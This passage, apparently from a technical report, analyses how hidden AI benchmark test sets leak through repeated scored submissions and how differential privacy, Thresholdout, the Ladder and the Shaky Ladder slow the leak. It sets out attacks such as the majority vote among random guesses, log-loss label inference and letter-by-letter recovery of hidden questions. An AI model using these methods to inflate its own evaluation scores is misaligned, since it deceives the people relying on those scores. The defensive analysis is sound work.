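Some test sets already have a suitable structure. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of question answering on Thai law, has a hidden set of 500 items, with 29 or 30 from each of 17 areas of law. If its evaluators marked each answer right or wrong, publishing one breakdown by area at ε = 1 would require adding noise with a standard deviation of about 5 points to each area's score. The sampling error in each score would be 8.5 points at 70% accuracy.

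Even so, a developer should be careful about acting on one bad topic score. Among 20 topics with a noise scale of 2 points, the largest error from noise alone will be about 7 points on average. At a total of ε = 1, two breakdowns of the 1,000-item set would each have 5.7 points of noise, and ten would each have 28, which is too much for them to be useful. A 100-item set with five items per topic has 28 points of noise in its first breakdown. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) found that detailed feedback also makes a test set unreliable sooner when developers adapt to it.

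### Near-duplicate items

If ten versions of one problem are each protected at ε = 1, the family as a whole is protected only at ε = 10, so an observer's odds that the family is in the test set can grow by a factor of about 22,000. A model that can solve only that problem will score 1% if the family is in the test set and 0% if it isn't, and noise with a scale of 0.1 points is too small to hide that difference. To protect the family at ε = 1, the evaluator needs ten times as much noise.

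If δ is above zero, it grows too. Vadhan's rule for groups turns a guarantee of (ε, δ) for one item into (kε, k·e^(kε)·δ) for k items. Starting from ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, a family of ten gets ε = 10 and δ = 0.22, which is hardly any protection. Bun and Steinke prove a better bound for Gaussian noise, in which ρ grows to k²ρ. For ten items, this gives an ε of about 11.6 with δ still at 10⁻⁶.

Similar items are probably common. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) measured how much prompts cluster, using a statistic near 0.5 for randomly scattered points and close to 1 for tight clusters. Every benchmark it examined scored above 0.6, which is evidence of some clustering but doesn't show how many items are close copies. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out a likely cause in safety tests, where testers generate prompts from a modest number of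 templates and paraphrases.

Families of similar items also make the score less certain, because a model that gets one version right will tend to get the others right. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends adjusting standard errors for this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* uses a common approximation, which divides the number of items by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the average family size and r is the correlation between results within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. A test of 1,000 items is then equivalent to about 526 independent ones, and the sampling error at 70% accuracy rises from 1.45 to 2.0 points. Laplace noise that protects whole families at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so a single report would still be useful, but there would be little room for a second or third.

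Removing near-duplicates is easier than hiding them with noise. The hidden set of *NitiBench+* contains only one item from each group of items that share a question. Its public validation items don't share questions with the hidden set, so releasing them doesn't reveal the hidden questions.

### Facts about the whole test set

Item-level noise doesn't hide facts about the whole test set, so a developer can use scores to estimate the test's mix of subjects. It can submit a model that answers organic chemistry questions and refuses everything else. If the model scores 12% on 1,000 items at ε = 1, the developer can be fairly sure that organic chemistry makes up at least 11.7% of the test, and can train its next model accordingly. This matters less if the evaluator publishes the test's design, as Truong and colleagues recommend, because the mix of subjects would then be public.

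Reports that reveal the mix of subjects may still reveal very little about the items. Bun and Steinke prove that if the evaluator chooses each of the n items in a dataset independently, reports carry on average at most ρn nats of information about the dataset (one nat is about 1.44 bits). At the privacy level used for Gaussian noise in the table, all the reports on 1,000 items together carry at most about 25 bits. The answer key to 1,000 questions with four options each can contain 2,000 bits, so the developers will learn at most a tiny part of it.

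If the items depend on one another, the limit rises to ρn², or about 25,000 bits, which is more than the whole key contains.

### Measures that one item can change a lot

The noise calculations for accuracy assume that replacing one item changes the score by at most 1/n. This is true only if the model answers each item independently. In the attack on the face recognition test it doesn't, because Bob's photo determines how the program handles every other picture. Removing his photo can move the score across most of its range, and noise with a scale of 0.1 points would not protect him. An evaluator therefore has to run each item separately and clear the model's memory in between. If the evaluator puts 20 questions into one prompt, replacing one of them could change all 20 answers, and the sensitivity rises to 20/n.

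With some data, the evaluator can't treat the test items separately. Fraud detectors often work on a graph, a network of accounts linked by their dealings, and rate each account partly by its neighbours. Goldberg and colleagues score detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random fraudulent account as more suspicious than a random honest one. If the accounts were separate rows in a table, changing one honest account would change the AUC by at most one divided by the number of honest accounts. On a graph, changing one account's connections can alter the ratings of all the others. The sensitivity is then 1, the full range of the AUC, and the noise needed to hide one account is large enough to obscure the score.

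They tried two ways around this, using networks of Yelp reviewers, Amazon reviewers, academic peer reviewers and Bitcoin transactions. One was to split the honest accounts into groups, test the detector on each group and publish the average score with added noise. Each honest account affects only one group, so with 20 groups the sensitivity falls to 1/20, and at ε = 5 the noise scale is 0.01. But splitting the network destroys many of the connections that detectors rely on. This raised some detectors' scores and lowered others', which made comparisons unreliable.

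The other way was to measure statistics of the real network, add noise to them, and test the detectors on an artificial network with the same statistics. Simple statistics, such as the number of connections, stayed mostly accurate after the noise was added but described the network poorly. The noise destroyed the full list of connections, which would have described the network perfectly. With the error measured on one dataset, a network with 50 connections would lose 42 of them and gain 50 false ones.

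Goldberg and colleagues conclude that current methods lose too much accuracy on graph data to be useful. Most of their results are for ε = 5, which is already a weak guarantee. In one partial exception, splitting worked well for picking the best detector on the Bitcoin network, which has very few connections.

Even when items are independent, some formulas magnify the effect of a single one. Goldberg and colleagues found the F1 score even harder to publish accurately than AUC. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged items that are real cases and the share of real cases that the model flags. Suppose a test asks models to find security flaws in 1,000 programs, and only ten have any. A model that flags exactly those ten has an F1 of 1. If it misses one, its F1 falls by 5.3 percentage points, to 18/19, while its accuracy falls by only 0.1 points. The evaluator could instead publish noisy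 counts of hits and false alarms and let readers work out F1, but an error of one or two hits matters a lot when there are only ten to find.

Rescaling has a similar effect. Suppose an evaluator sets the weakest model to 0 and the strongest to 100, and their raw scores on a 1,000-item test are 70% and 71%. The two models differ by ten correct answers, so one more correct answer moves a model in between by 10 points. The evaluator should add noise to the raw scores first and then rescale the noisy scores, which doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. The rescaled scores will still be very noisy if the models are close together.

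Rankings are unstable for the same reason. On Chatbot Arena, users vote for the better of two models' answers, and a statistical model turns the votes into a ranking. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the most influential votes, removed them and recalculated the ranking. Removing 0.003% of the votes, equivalent to one or two in a dataset of 50,000, was enough to change the top model. Votes missing by chance would rarely matter this much, but differential privacy has to cover such worst cases.

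An evaluator can avoid the problem by ranking models on their noisy scores. To announce a winner, it can add noise to every score and publish only the name of the top model. Goldberg and colleagues note that the resulting privacy loss doesn't grow with the number of submissions. Replacing an item can raise one model's score while lowering another's, so the noise scale should be twice the usual one. With 1,000 items and ε = 1, that scale is still only 0.2 points. The announced winner may be wrong, but probably only if another model is within a point or so.

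The most revealing measure may be log-loss, which scores the probabilities a model gives to the correct answers. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) proves that a single exact log-loss score can reveal every label in a test set. For example, a developer could answer three yes-or-no questions with odds of 2 to 1, 3 to 1 and 5 to 1 in favour of "yes". From the reported loss, it can calculate the product of the odds on the questions whose correct answer is yes. If the product is 10, the correct answers must be yes, no and yes, because 2 × 5 is the only way to get 10 from these primes. With more primes and enough decimal places, this works for any number of questions.

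Aggarwal and colleagues also describe attacks that succeed when the evaluator adds some noise. The noise has to match the sensitivity, but log-loss has no upper limit, because it keeps growing as the probability a model gives the correct answer approaches zero. An evaluator can cap the loss by treating any probability below 1% as 1%. Each item then adds between 0 and 4.6 to the total, so the average over 1,000 items has a sensitivity of 0.0046, and Laplace noise of that scale is enough for one report at ε = 1.

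## How do repeated submissions leak a hidden test set?

A model's score on 1,000 test items estimates how well it would do on all the questions the evaluator could have asked. The estimate is fair only if the items had no influence on the model. When a developer reads a score, changes its model and submits again, the items influence the new version through the score. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that the usual statistical guarantee for a hidden test set then no longer holds, even if nobody has seen an item.

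Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a model, each with a small change that doesn't improve it. Each change alters the results on 100 of the 1,000 items at random, which moves the score up or down by about 1 percentage point. On average, the best of the 20 versions will score 1.9 points above the original. The developer keeps that version and tries 20 more changes, and the score goes up again. This rise in the score without any improvement on new questions is called adaptive overfitting.

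Correcting for the number of submissions is easy if the developer chooses them all in advance. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives the standard formula. With k models and n test items, the chance that at least one score is wrong by more than t is at most 2k·e^(−2t²n). On 1,000 items, a single score is within 4.3 points of the truth with 95% confidence. With 100 scores, all of them are within 6.4 points at the same confidence.

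For adaptive submissions, the formula has to cover every model the developer might have submitted after any possible series of scores. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) counts these models. An exact score on n items has n + 1 possible values, so even a developer with a fixed plan for responding to scores could submit any of (n + 1)^(k−1) models in round k. With 100 submissions on 1,000 items, the margin grows from 6.4 points to 59, which makes the guarantee useless.

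Besides causing overfitting, repeated scoring can reveal the answer key. A developer that recovers the key can train a model to recite it, but recovering it almost always takes deliberate effort. An honest developer can overfit without learning any of the answers, by keeping whatever changes raise its score. The evaluator can detect overfitting by testing the model on new items from the same source, where the false gain disappears.

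### How much information a score carries

An exact score on 1,000 items has 1,001 possible values, so it carries at most about 10 bits of information. If the items are yes-or-no questions with unpredictable answers, the answer key contains 1,000 bits. Recovering the whole key therefore takes at least 100 scores, whatever strategy the developer uses.

A simple method takes about ten times as many submissions. The developer answers "yes" to every question, then changes one answer at a time. The score rises by 0.1 points if the right answer to that question is "no" and falls if it is "yes".

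A developer that hasn't seen the questions can still try to target one by giving its model a rule, such as reversing its usual answer to any question that mentions benzene. If only one question mentions it, the developer can tell from the change in its score whether the usual answer was right.

The wording of an unseen question is much safer. Scores from models that just try to answer can't reveal it, because any two questions that every model gets right have the same effect on the scores. A developer could still recover a question one character at a time by submitting models built for the purpose. Each model would answer normally but refuse any question that begins with certain letters. If the score falls by 0.1 points, one question that the model would have answered correctly begins that way. Five such tests can identify one of 32 characters, so a 300-character question would take about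 1,500 submissions. An evaluator could block this method by adding enough noise to the scores to hide the effect of any single question.

Counting the bits revealed limits the total leak but doesn't protect any particular item, because, as Dwork and colleagues point out, even a few bits about a single record violate differential privacy.

### A majority vote among random guesses

Blum and Hardt show how quickly exact scores can become misleading when a developer deliberately exploits them. In their example, the test consists of yes-or-no questions, and the developer knows nothing about the answers.

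1. The attacker makes many submissions, each of which answers every question at random.
2. It keeps the submissions that scored at least 50% and discards the rest.
3. Its final submission answers each question with the majority vote of the ones it kept.

On 1,000 questions, a random submission gets about 500 right, give or take 16. The submissions that the attacker keeps get about 513 right on average, purely by luck, so each has a 51.3% chance of being right on any one question. The vote adds up these small advantages. With m submissions voting, the expected lead of the right answer grows in proportion to m, while the random variation in the vote grows only with √m, so the lead relative to the variation grows with √m. The attacker keeps about half of the k submissions, so the false gain grows with √k until the score gets close to 100%. On a larger test, luck changes each score by a smaller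 percentage, so with n questions the gain is proportional to √(k/n).

The table applies this arithmetic to 1,000 questions. For comparison, it also shows the margin of error for submissions chosen in advance.

| Submissions | Margin if chosen in advance (95% confidence) | Average false gain from the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 points | 2 points |
| 100 | 6.4 points | 7 points |
| 1,000 | 7.3 points | 21 points |
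| 10,000 | 8.0 points | 46 points |

After 10,000 submissions, the attacker scores about 96% on the test and would still get only 50% on new questions.

Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 random labels, using 4,000 of them for the public score, and averaged five runs. They rounded scores to five decimal places, as the competition platform Kaggle does. The public score quickly became misleadingly high as the number of submissions grew, but the final submission did no better than a coin toss on the other 8,000 labels. They also proved that the attack works even if each reported score is off by as much as 1/√n, where n is the number of labels used for the public score. With 4,000 labels, that is 1.6 percentage points.

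In their version, the attacker submits a list of answers. A developer that submits a model can do the same without seeing any questions. Each submitted model calculates its random guesses from the text of the question with a fixed scrambling rule, so it always gives the same guess to the same question. The final model recalculates the guesses of all the submissions that scored well and answers with the majority guess. Allouah and Duchi ran a similar attack on language-model benchmarks, using submissions that chose at random between two real models for each prompt.

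### A limit on every scoring method

An evaluator can resist the majority vote by adding noise to its scores, but no efficient method can keep giving accurate answers forever. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, consider an evaluator with n items drawn from a much larger population. An analyst repeatedly asks what share of the population has some property, such as being a question that a certain model gets right, and chooses each query based on earlier answers. Hardt and Ullman prove that no efficient method can keep every answer close to the truth for the whole population for more than about n³ queries. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lower the limit to about n². It can't be lowered much further, because an efficient method that uses differential privacy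 can accurately answer almost that many queries.

The proofs describe an attack by an analyst who knows the population but not which items the evaluator drew. It relies on fingerprinting codes, which computer scientists invented to trace pirated films. A distributor puts a different pattern of marks in each customer's copy. Even if several customers mix their copies to hide the marks, the distributor can identify at least one of them from the pattern in the pirated version. In the attack, each item in the population has its own pattern, and the evaluator's answers mix the patterns of the items it holds. The analyst identifies one of these items, leaves it out of later queries and looks for the next. Once the analyst has found nearly all of them, the evaluator has too little data left to answer accurately.

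Hardt and Ullman's attack needs about n² queries to find each item, or about n³ in total. Steinke and Ullman's code finds almost all the items with about n² queries in total. They also prove that an evaluator that answers about n² queries accurately reveals essentially all of its data, while one that answers somewhat fewer can do so with full differential privacy.

For 1,000 items, n² is a million submissions, ignoring constants, and few evaluators will ever receive that many. But with exact scores, the majority vote gains 21 points after only 1,000 submissions.

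Both results assume that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on them. The attack uses encryption so that the queries reveal nothing to the evaluator about items it doesn't hold. Hardt and Ullman don't need this assumption when the evaluator's answers depend only on its own items, as they do for any evaluator that just runs models on its test set. Neither paper needs it when each item has enough yes-or-no attributes, about n² in Steinke and Ullman's version.

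The main results don't depend on the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. One-way functions only have to be too hard to reverse in polynomial time, so they could exist even if the hypothesis is false. Both papers on adaptive queries also mention a stronger assumption, that some one-way functions take exponential time to reverse, which extends the results to items with very few attributes. This assumption is more closely tied to the hypothesis, because if 3-SAT can be solved in less than exponential time, so can the problem of reversing any function computed by a linear-size circuit.

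### What happens in practice

Researchers have looked for adaptive overfitting on heavily used test sets and found surprisingly little. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images that developers had used for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, then tested a wide range of old and new models.

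Every model did worse on the new images, with accuracy falling by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. Although these drops look like overfitting, the models stayed in almost the same order. Newer models, whose developers had had the most time to adapt to the old test sets, tended to lose less. Each extra point on the old test set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. If the progress had come from overfitting, each extra point on the old test set should have gone with less than one extra point on the new one.

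Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest candidate images, they recovered the original ImageNet scores almost exactly. The experiment still can't fully separate overfitting from a change in difficulty, because the difficulty of the new images depends on how people chose them.

Kaggle competitions avoid this problem because the platform usually splits each test set at random. Contestants see their scores on the public part during the competition, and their scores on the private part decide the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. The scores agreed closely in most competitions. Even among the top tenth of submissions, the gap that overfitting might explain was usually less than 1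 point.

One of these competitions, on speech recognition, had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public test items, so the majority vote could in theory have produced a nearly perfect public score. But the top submissions did slightly better on the private items than on the public ones.

The exceptions matter for evaluators with small test sets. Of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, five had unusually large gaps. One had a public test set of 90 items, and another had about 4,000 brain recordings from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues attribute the gaps to small or badly split test sets rather than to overfitting, but they tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 items to protect against overfitting. Many private tests of language models are far smaller.

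One reason for the good results is that models tend to make the same mistakes. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were, on average, both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. When a new model fails on nearly the same images as the last one, luck affects both scores in much the same way, so the new model is unlikely to score much higher by luck alone. Mania and colleagues calculated that this similarity at least quadruples the number of models that the ImageNet test set can reliably score, if developers choose the models in advance.

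Developers also make limited use of the feedback. Blum and Hardt suggest that many of them only check whether a new model clearly beats their previous best, and ignore the small score differences that the majority vote relies on. This explanation is weaker for tests that report several measures, because a model can then be the best in many ways, as Allouah and Duchi argue.

Leakage also depends on the number of possible answers. Mania and colleagues cite evidence that test sets with more classes are harder to overfit. Random guesses at yes-or-no questions are right half the time, so their scores vary enough to be useful to an attacker. Guesses at long numerical answers almost always score zero, which reveals very little.

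These studies are reassuring about ordinary development, but they provide much less evidence about developers who attack the test on purpose. Allouah and Duchi note that the commercial value of language-model rankings gives developers a reason to try.

### Ten thousand scores on 100 puzzles

The ARC-AGI puzzles show what an evaluator may do when it can't tell whether its test set is still reliable. The first version used the same 100 private tasks from 2019 onward. After the 2024 contest, its organiser, ARC Prize, warned that about 10,000 submission attempts had created a risk of overfitting. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) estimate in *ARC-AGI-2* that four competitions had disclosed about 10,000 scores on these tasks. They write that any one score reveals little, but that over thousands of attempts participants can infer what the hidden tasks are like by seeing which changes raise their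 scores.

They describe this as a risk but don't show that it happened. The tasks are hard to attack by voting, because each answer is a grid of up to 30 by 30 coloured cells and random guesses would score zero. Their results also allow a rough check for overfitting. The winning team of 2024 scored 53.5% on the old private set and 56% on a separate set of 100 hidden tasks that the organisers introduced that year. Large-scale overfitting to the old set should have made the second score clearly lower. This can't rule out a small effect, since each score has a sampling error of about 5 points and nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty.

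ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has new hidden tasks and uses two sets where the old version used one private set. Teams get their scores during a competition from the semi-private tasks, and 120 private tasks decide the final result. Chollet and colleagues tested the tasks on people and matched the sets so that average human accuracy differed by no more than 1 point. A difference in difficulty is therefore a less likely explanation if a model does much better on one set than on the other.

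The final ranking no longer depends on the tasks that provide feedback, but those tasks still become less reliable with repeated use. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, that year's competition drew 15,154 entries, more than the estimated total for the four earlier competitions combined. ARC Prize now plans to release a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. It also compares models' scores on the public and semi-private tasks. Developers can study the public tasks freely, so models should score higher on them. If the gap shrinks, the semi-private tasks may have leaked or developers may have overfitted to them.

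## Which leaderboard designs slow the leak?

An evaluator can slow adaptive overfitting by adding noise to its scores or by publishing fewer of them, and most proposed leaderboard designs do both. The argument for noise relies on a theorem that connects differential privacy with scores close to how well a model would do on new questions from the same source.

### Why privacy limits overfitting

Suppose a developer chooses a model using only differentially private reports on a test set. If δ is zero, we can show with a short argument that there is a limit to how much the model's score on that test set can overstate its performance on new data.

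1. Pick any item in the test set and imagine that the evaluator had drawn a different question in its place.
2. The original item would then have had no influence on the developer's choice, so it would be a fair test. On average, the chosen model would get it right as often as any new question.
3. Putting the original item back changes the probability of each possible choice by at most a factor of e^ε. The chance that the chosen model gets the item right therefore grows by at most that factor.
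4. The same is true of every item, so the average score on the test set is at most e^ε times the average accuracy on new questions.

At ε = 0.01, the test set can inflate the score by about 1 percentage point on average. Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, call this observation folklore and credit it to Frank McSherry. It covers only the average, but an evaluator who wants an error bar on a score needs a limit that holds with high probability. Results that give such a limit are called transfer theorems.

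Hardt (2017) quotes a result by Raef Bassily and colleagues in *Climbing a shaky ladder*. Suppose an (ε, δ)-differentially private procedure picks a model using n random items. Let ε be below 1/3, δ below ε/4, and n at least ln(4ε/δ)/ε². Then the probability that the model's score on those items differs from its true accuracy by more than 18ε is less than δ/ε.

With 5,000 items, this guarantees almost nothing. For a failure probability of 5%, δ has to be ε/20, and the condition on n then requires ε to be at least 0.03. The permitted gap, 18ε, is 53 percentage points. The evaluator would need about 570,000 items to bring the gap down to 5 points.

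### Tighter versions

The theorem Hardt quotes improves on an earlier version. According to *More General Queries and Less Generalization Error in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015), the original required a δ of roughly (β/k)^(1/α) for k queries with error α and failure probability β. For 100 queries, a 10-point error and 95% confidence, δ would have to be about 10⁻³³.

*Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2019) gives a much tighter limit on overfitting for Gaussian noise. The last column of the table adds the noise itself to this limit, using the amount of noise that makes the total smallest. The column before it shows a simple alternative, where the evaluator splits its 5,000 items into equal batches and uses a new batch for each submission. All errors are in percentage points and hold for every score at once with 95% confidence.

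| Submissions | Chosen in advance, exact scores | Adaptive, new batch each time | Adaptive, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 7.7 | 20 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 29 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | no guarantee | 63 |

In theory, the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of submissions with splitting, but only in proportion to its square root with noise. But Rogers and colleagues found that noise outperforms splitting only when both the dataset and the number of submissions are large. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) gives similar advice based on rounds of adaptivity, the length of the longest chain of submissions in which each depends on the one before. It recommends Gaussian noise for long chains, and splitting or a reusable holdout such as Thresholdout for short ones.

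Jung and colleagues later found a simpler proof with better constants. They imagine redrawing the test set after the evaluator has given all its answers, choosing each possible set in proportion to its probability given those answers. Accurate answers must still fit the redrawn set, so they must be close to the average over all such sets. Differential privacy ensures that this average is close to the truth, because the answers can't have changed the odds on any item by much. When δ is zero, the argument replaces 18ε with e^ε − 1, plus the noise and a small allowance. Their bounds become better than splitting at far smaller dataset sizes than Bassily and colleagues' bounds do.

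Better proofs may not strengthen the guarantees much further. With 5,000 data points, Rogers and colleagues found a way to choose queries that brought the typical error within a factor of 2.5 of their upper limit, even at 50,000 queries. The guarantees are weak mainly because they have to cover a developer who is trying to overfit.

### Hiding items and keeping scores honest

Protecting items and guaranteeing accurate scores place different demands on ε. If an evaluator publishes 100 scores on 5,000 items at a total ε of 1, with δ at 10⁻⁶, each score needs Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. That may be acceptable protection for the items, but by the calculation behind the table, the same noise guarantees only that the scores are within 65 points of the truth. The 35-point guarantee requires noise of 3.7 points per score, which protects items at an ε of about 0.3.

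The noise at ε = 1 still helps in practice. With 100 submissions on 5,000 yes-or-no questions, a majority vote among random guesses would produce a false gain of less than 2 points, compared with about 3 without the noise. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that every other attack would gain as little.

### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout for an analyst who works with one dataset and wants to check results against a second, hidden one. In AI testing, the first dataset could be public practice items from the same source as the hidden items. The evaluator chooses a tolerance, a noise level σ and a budget of B corrections.

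1. The evaluator adds Laplace noise of scale 2σ to the tolerance.
2. When a model arrives, it computes the gap between the model's scores on the public and hidden items, and compares the gap with the noisy tolerance plus fresh noise of scale 4σ.
3. If the gap is smaller, the evaluator reports the public score. The developer could have calculated that itself, so it learns only that the hidden score is probably close.
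4. If the gap is larger, the evaluator reports the hidden score with noise of scale σ. It then takes one correction off the budget and draws new noise for the tolerance.
5. When the budget runs out, the evaluator stops answering.

Dwork and colleagues prove that this is differentially private with ε = 2B/(σn) and δ = 0 for n hidden items. With 1,000 items, σ at 1 point and five corrections, ε is 1. The number of submissions doesn't appear in the formula because confirmations add almost no privacy loss. Replacing one item moves every gap by at most 1/n, so shifting the noisy tolerance once by 1/n can offset the effect on a whole run of confirmations. This method of noisy comparison with a threshold is called the sparse vector technique.

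The comparisons are imprecise at this noise level. Even with a tolerance of 10 points, a model with identical public and hidden scores would trigger a correction about one time in 20.

In theory, the number of submissions can grow exponentially with the number of items, n, as long as the number of overfitted submissions stays below about n². The constants are again very large. For 100 submissions, a 10-point error and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 1.4 million hidden items to allow a single correction.

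Developers of language models can train on public practice items, so their models may do much better on those than on the hidden ones, and each new version would then use up a correction. Dwork and colleagues point out that the first score doesn't have to come from a public dataset, since the theorem covers any source of estimates. A developer could predict its model's score, perhaps from its own internal tests, and the evaluator would either confirm the prediction or correct it.

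Rogers and colleagues developed this idea into a method called Guess and Check, in which each guess comes with an error bar. The evaluator tests both on held-out data, and every failed check makes later error bars wider. A developer that mostly guesses well can continue indefinitely. In their experiments, the error bars were sometimes orders of magnitude narrower than the worst-case guarantees, and they were narrower than those from data splitting even with modest amounts of data. But the check adds no noise, so the method is not differentially private with respect to the held-out items.

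### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's Ladder adds no noise either. It posts a new score only if a submission beats the best posted score by more than a fixed margin, and it rounds the new score to the nearest multiple of that margin. Otherwise it leaves the old score up. The table shows five submissions to a test of 1,000 items with a margin of 1 point.

| Submission | Exact score | Score it has to beat | Posted score |
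|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3% | none | 70% |
| 2 | 70.9% | 71% | 70% |
| 3 | 71.6% | 71% | 72% |
| 4 | 72.8% | 73% | 72% |
| 5 | 73.4% | 73% | 73% |

The fourth model is 1.2 points better than the third, but the leaderboard had rounded the third model's score up, so the improvement doesn't show. The developer can't tell whether the fourth model is slightly better or much worse. This would be a serious drawback for a developer that wants to know whether a cheaper version has lost any ability.

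In return, the leaderboard stays accurate for much longer. Blum and Hardt require only that the posted score be close to the true accuracy of the best model so far. This is weaker than requiring an accurate score for every model, and the limit of about n² adaptive queries doesn't apply to it.

The proof counts how many different histories of posted scores a developer could see. With a margin of η, the posted score can rise at most about 1/η times. A list of when it rose and to what value describes the whole history, and takes about 1/η times a logarithm of the number of submissions, in bits. Exact scores on a 1,000-item test would take about 10 bits per submission. On a test of n items, the possible sampling error over all these histories is proportional to √(1/(ηn)), ignoring logarithms, and rounding adds an error of about η. The best choice of η makes the two equal, which happens when η³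 = 1/n, so the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3).

The Ladder isn't differentially private at any useful setting, because it has no randomness. Suppose the posted score is 70% and the margin is 1 point. A model with 711 correct answers out of 1,000 raises the posted score to 71%, but one with 710 leaves it at 70%. Replacing one test item can therefore change the result with certainty, and no finite ε allows that unless δ is 1. The Ladder can keep leaderboard scores accurate, but an evaluator can't rely on it to hide an item.

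Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets its margin automatically. It posts a new score, rounded only to the nearest 1/n, if the improvement is larger than the standard error of the difference between the new model and the previous best. They tried it on 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, which had 3,600 public test items. The ranking barely changed, and among the top ten on the public leaderboard, only places five to seven were in a different order. The differences weren't statistically significant.

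Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, broke this version by changing two answers at a time. If both answers go from wrong to right, the score rises by 2/n. That exceeds the standard error, which is only about 1.4/n because the two submissions agree on every other question, so the leaderboard posts the new score and reveals that both answers are correct. The self-adjusting margin shrinks when submissions are similar, and an attacker controls how similar they are. With a fixed margin of 1 point on 1,000 items, changing two answers would not change the posted score.

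### The Shaky Ladder

The ordinary majority-vote attack does badly against the Ladder, because random guesses soon stop beating the best score so far. Hardt describes a way around this if the attacker already knows the answers to some easy questions. The attacker first gets those questions wrong on purpose, then answers a few more of them correctly in each submission, so that each score beats the last by enough to be posted. The attacker guesses randomly on the other questions and, knowing how much the easy ones contribute, can work out from each posted score how well the guesses did.

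Hardt proves that no leaderboard can beat the n^(−1/3) rate if the scores it posts are usually within about 1/(2√n) of the exact ones. The Shaky Ladder gets past this limit by adding noise in three places:

- to the new model's score before comparing it with the record
- to the score that the model has to beat
- to any new score that the leaderboard posts.

After each new record, the evaluator draws fresh noise for the second of these.

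The Shaky Ladder is differentially private. Its total ε is √B times a base value that the evaluator chooses, where B is the number of new records. Submissions that don't set a record add nothing. The evaluator can't know B in advance, though the margin makes a large B unlikely. To promise a fixed total, the evaluator would have to limit the number of records.

Noise improves the rate because the possible overfitting now grows with √B. Let ε be the base value and λ the margin. The margin must exceed the noise, which is about 1/(εn). There can be about 1/λ records, so by the transfer theorem the possible overfitting is about ε/√λ. Setting this equal to λ, with λ = 1/(εn), gives ε = n^(−3/5) and an error of about n^(−2/5). The table shows what these rates would give, in percentage points, without constants or logarithms.

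| Items | Ladder, n^(−1/3) | Shaky Ladder, n^(−2/5) | Models chosen in advance, n^(−1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The constants reverse this order for realistic test sets. With 100 submissions, 5,000 items and a failure parameter of 5%, the settings in Hardt's proof give a margin of 62 points, so the leaderboard would hardly ever change. Hardt warns that these settings suit the proof and may be a poor choice in practice. In a simulation, much less noise mostly neutralised the majority vote: Gaussian noise about three times as large as the natural variation in a random guesser's score. For 5,000 yes-or-no questions, that noise would be 2.1 points.

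Hardt conjectured that some design could reach n^(−1/2), but showed that any improvement on n^(−2/5) would also improve the best known results for answering adaptive queries in general. Allouah and Duchi still listed the gap as open in 2026.

### Several accounts, or several developers

A leaderboard for competing teams has to keep more than one record, and Blum and Hardt suggest running a separate Ladder for each team or each rank. Separate Ladders for each team work as intended only if nobody has several accounts, because a developer with two accounts can use two series of scores to plan its next model. Developers who show each other their scores can do the same, so five developers who share everything are in effect one participant with five accounts.

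Zheng calculated how much this costs. The analysis uses a simplified Ladder that posts each account's best score so far, rounded to a multiple of η. Suppose a participant with M accounts makes k submissions to a test of n items. The probability that any posted score is wrong by more than η is at most

exp(−η²n/2 + (M/η + 1)·log₂(2k) + 1).

The bound stays small only if n grows roughly in proportion to M/η³. The number of submissions matters much less because it appears only inside the logarithm. With 5,000 items and 100 submissions, the guarantee at 95% confidence is about 16 points for one account and about 25 for five. The evaluator would need about 21,000 items to give five accounts the 16-point guarantee.

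Even 16 points is a much better guarantee than the 35 points for Gaussian noise, but the Ladder's guarantee covers less, because the Ladder gives most submissions no score. If a developer uses a new account for every submission, each submission counts as a first attempt and gets a score. The Ladder then protects no better than an ordinary leaderboard, so an evaluator has to know which developer made each submission.

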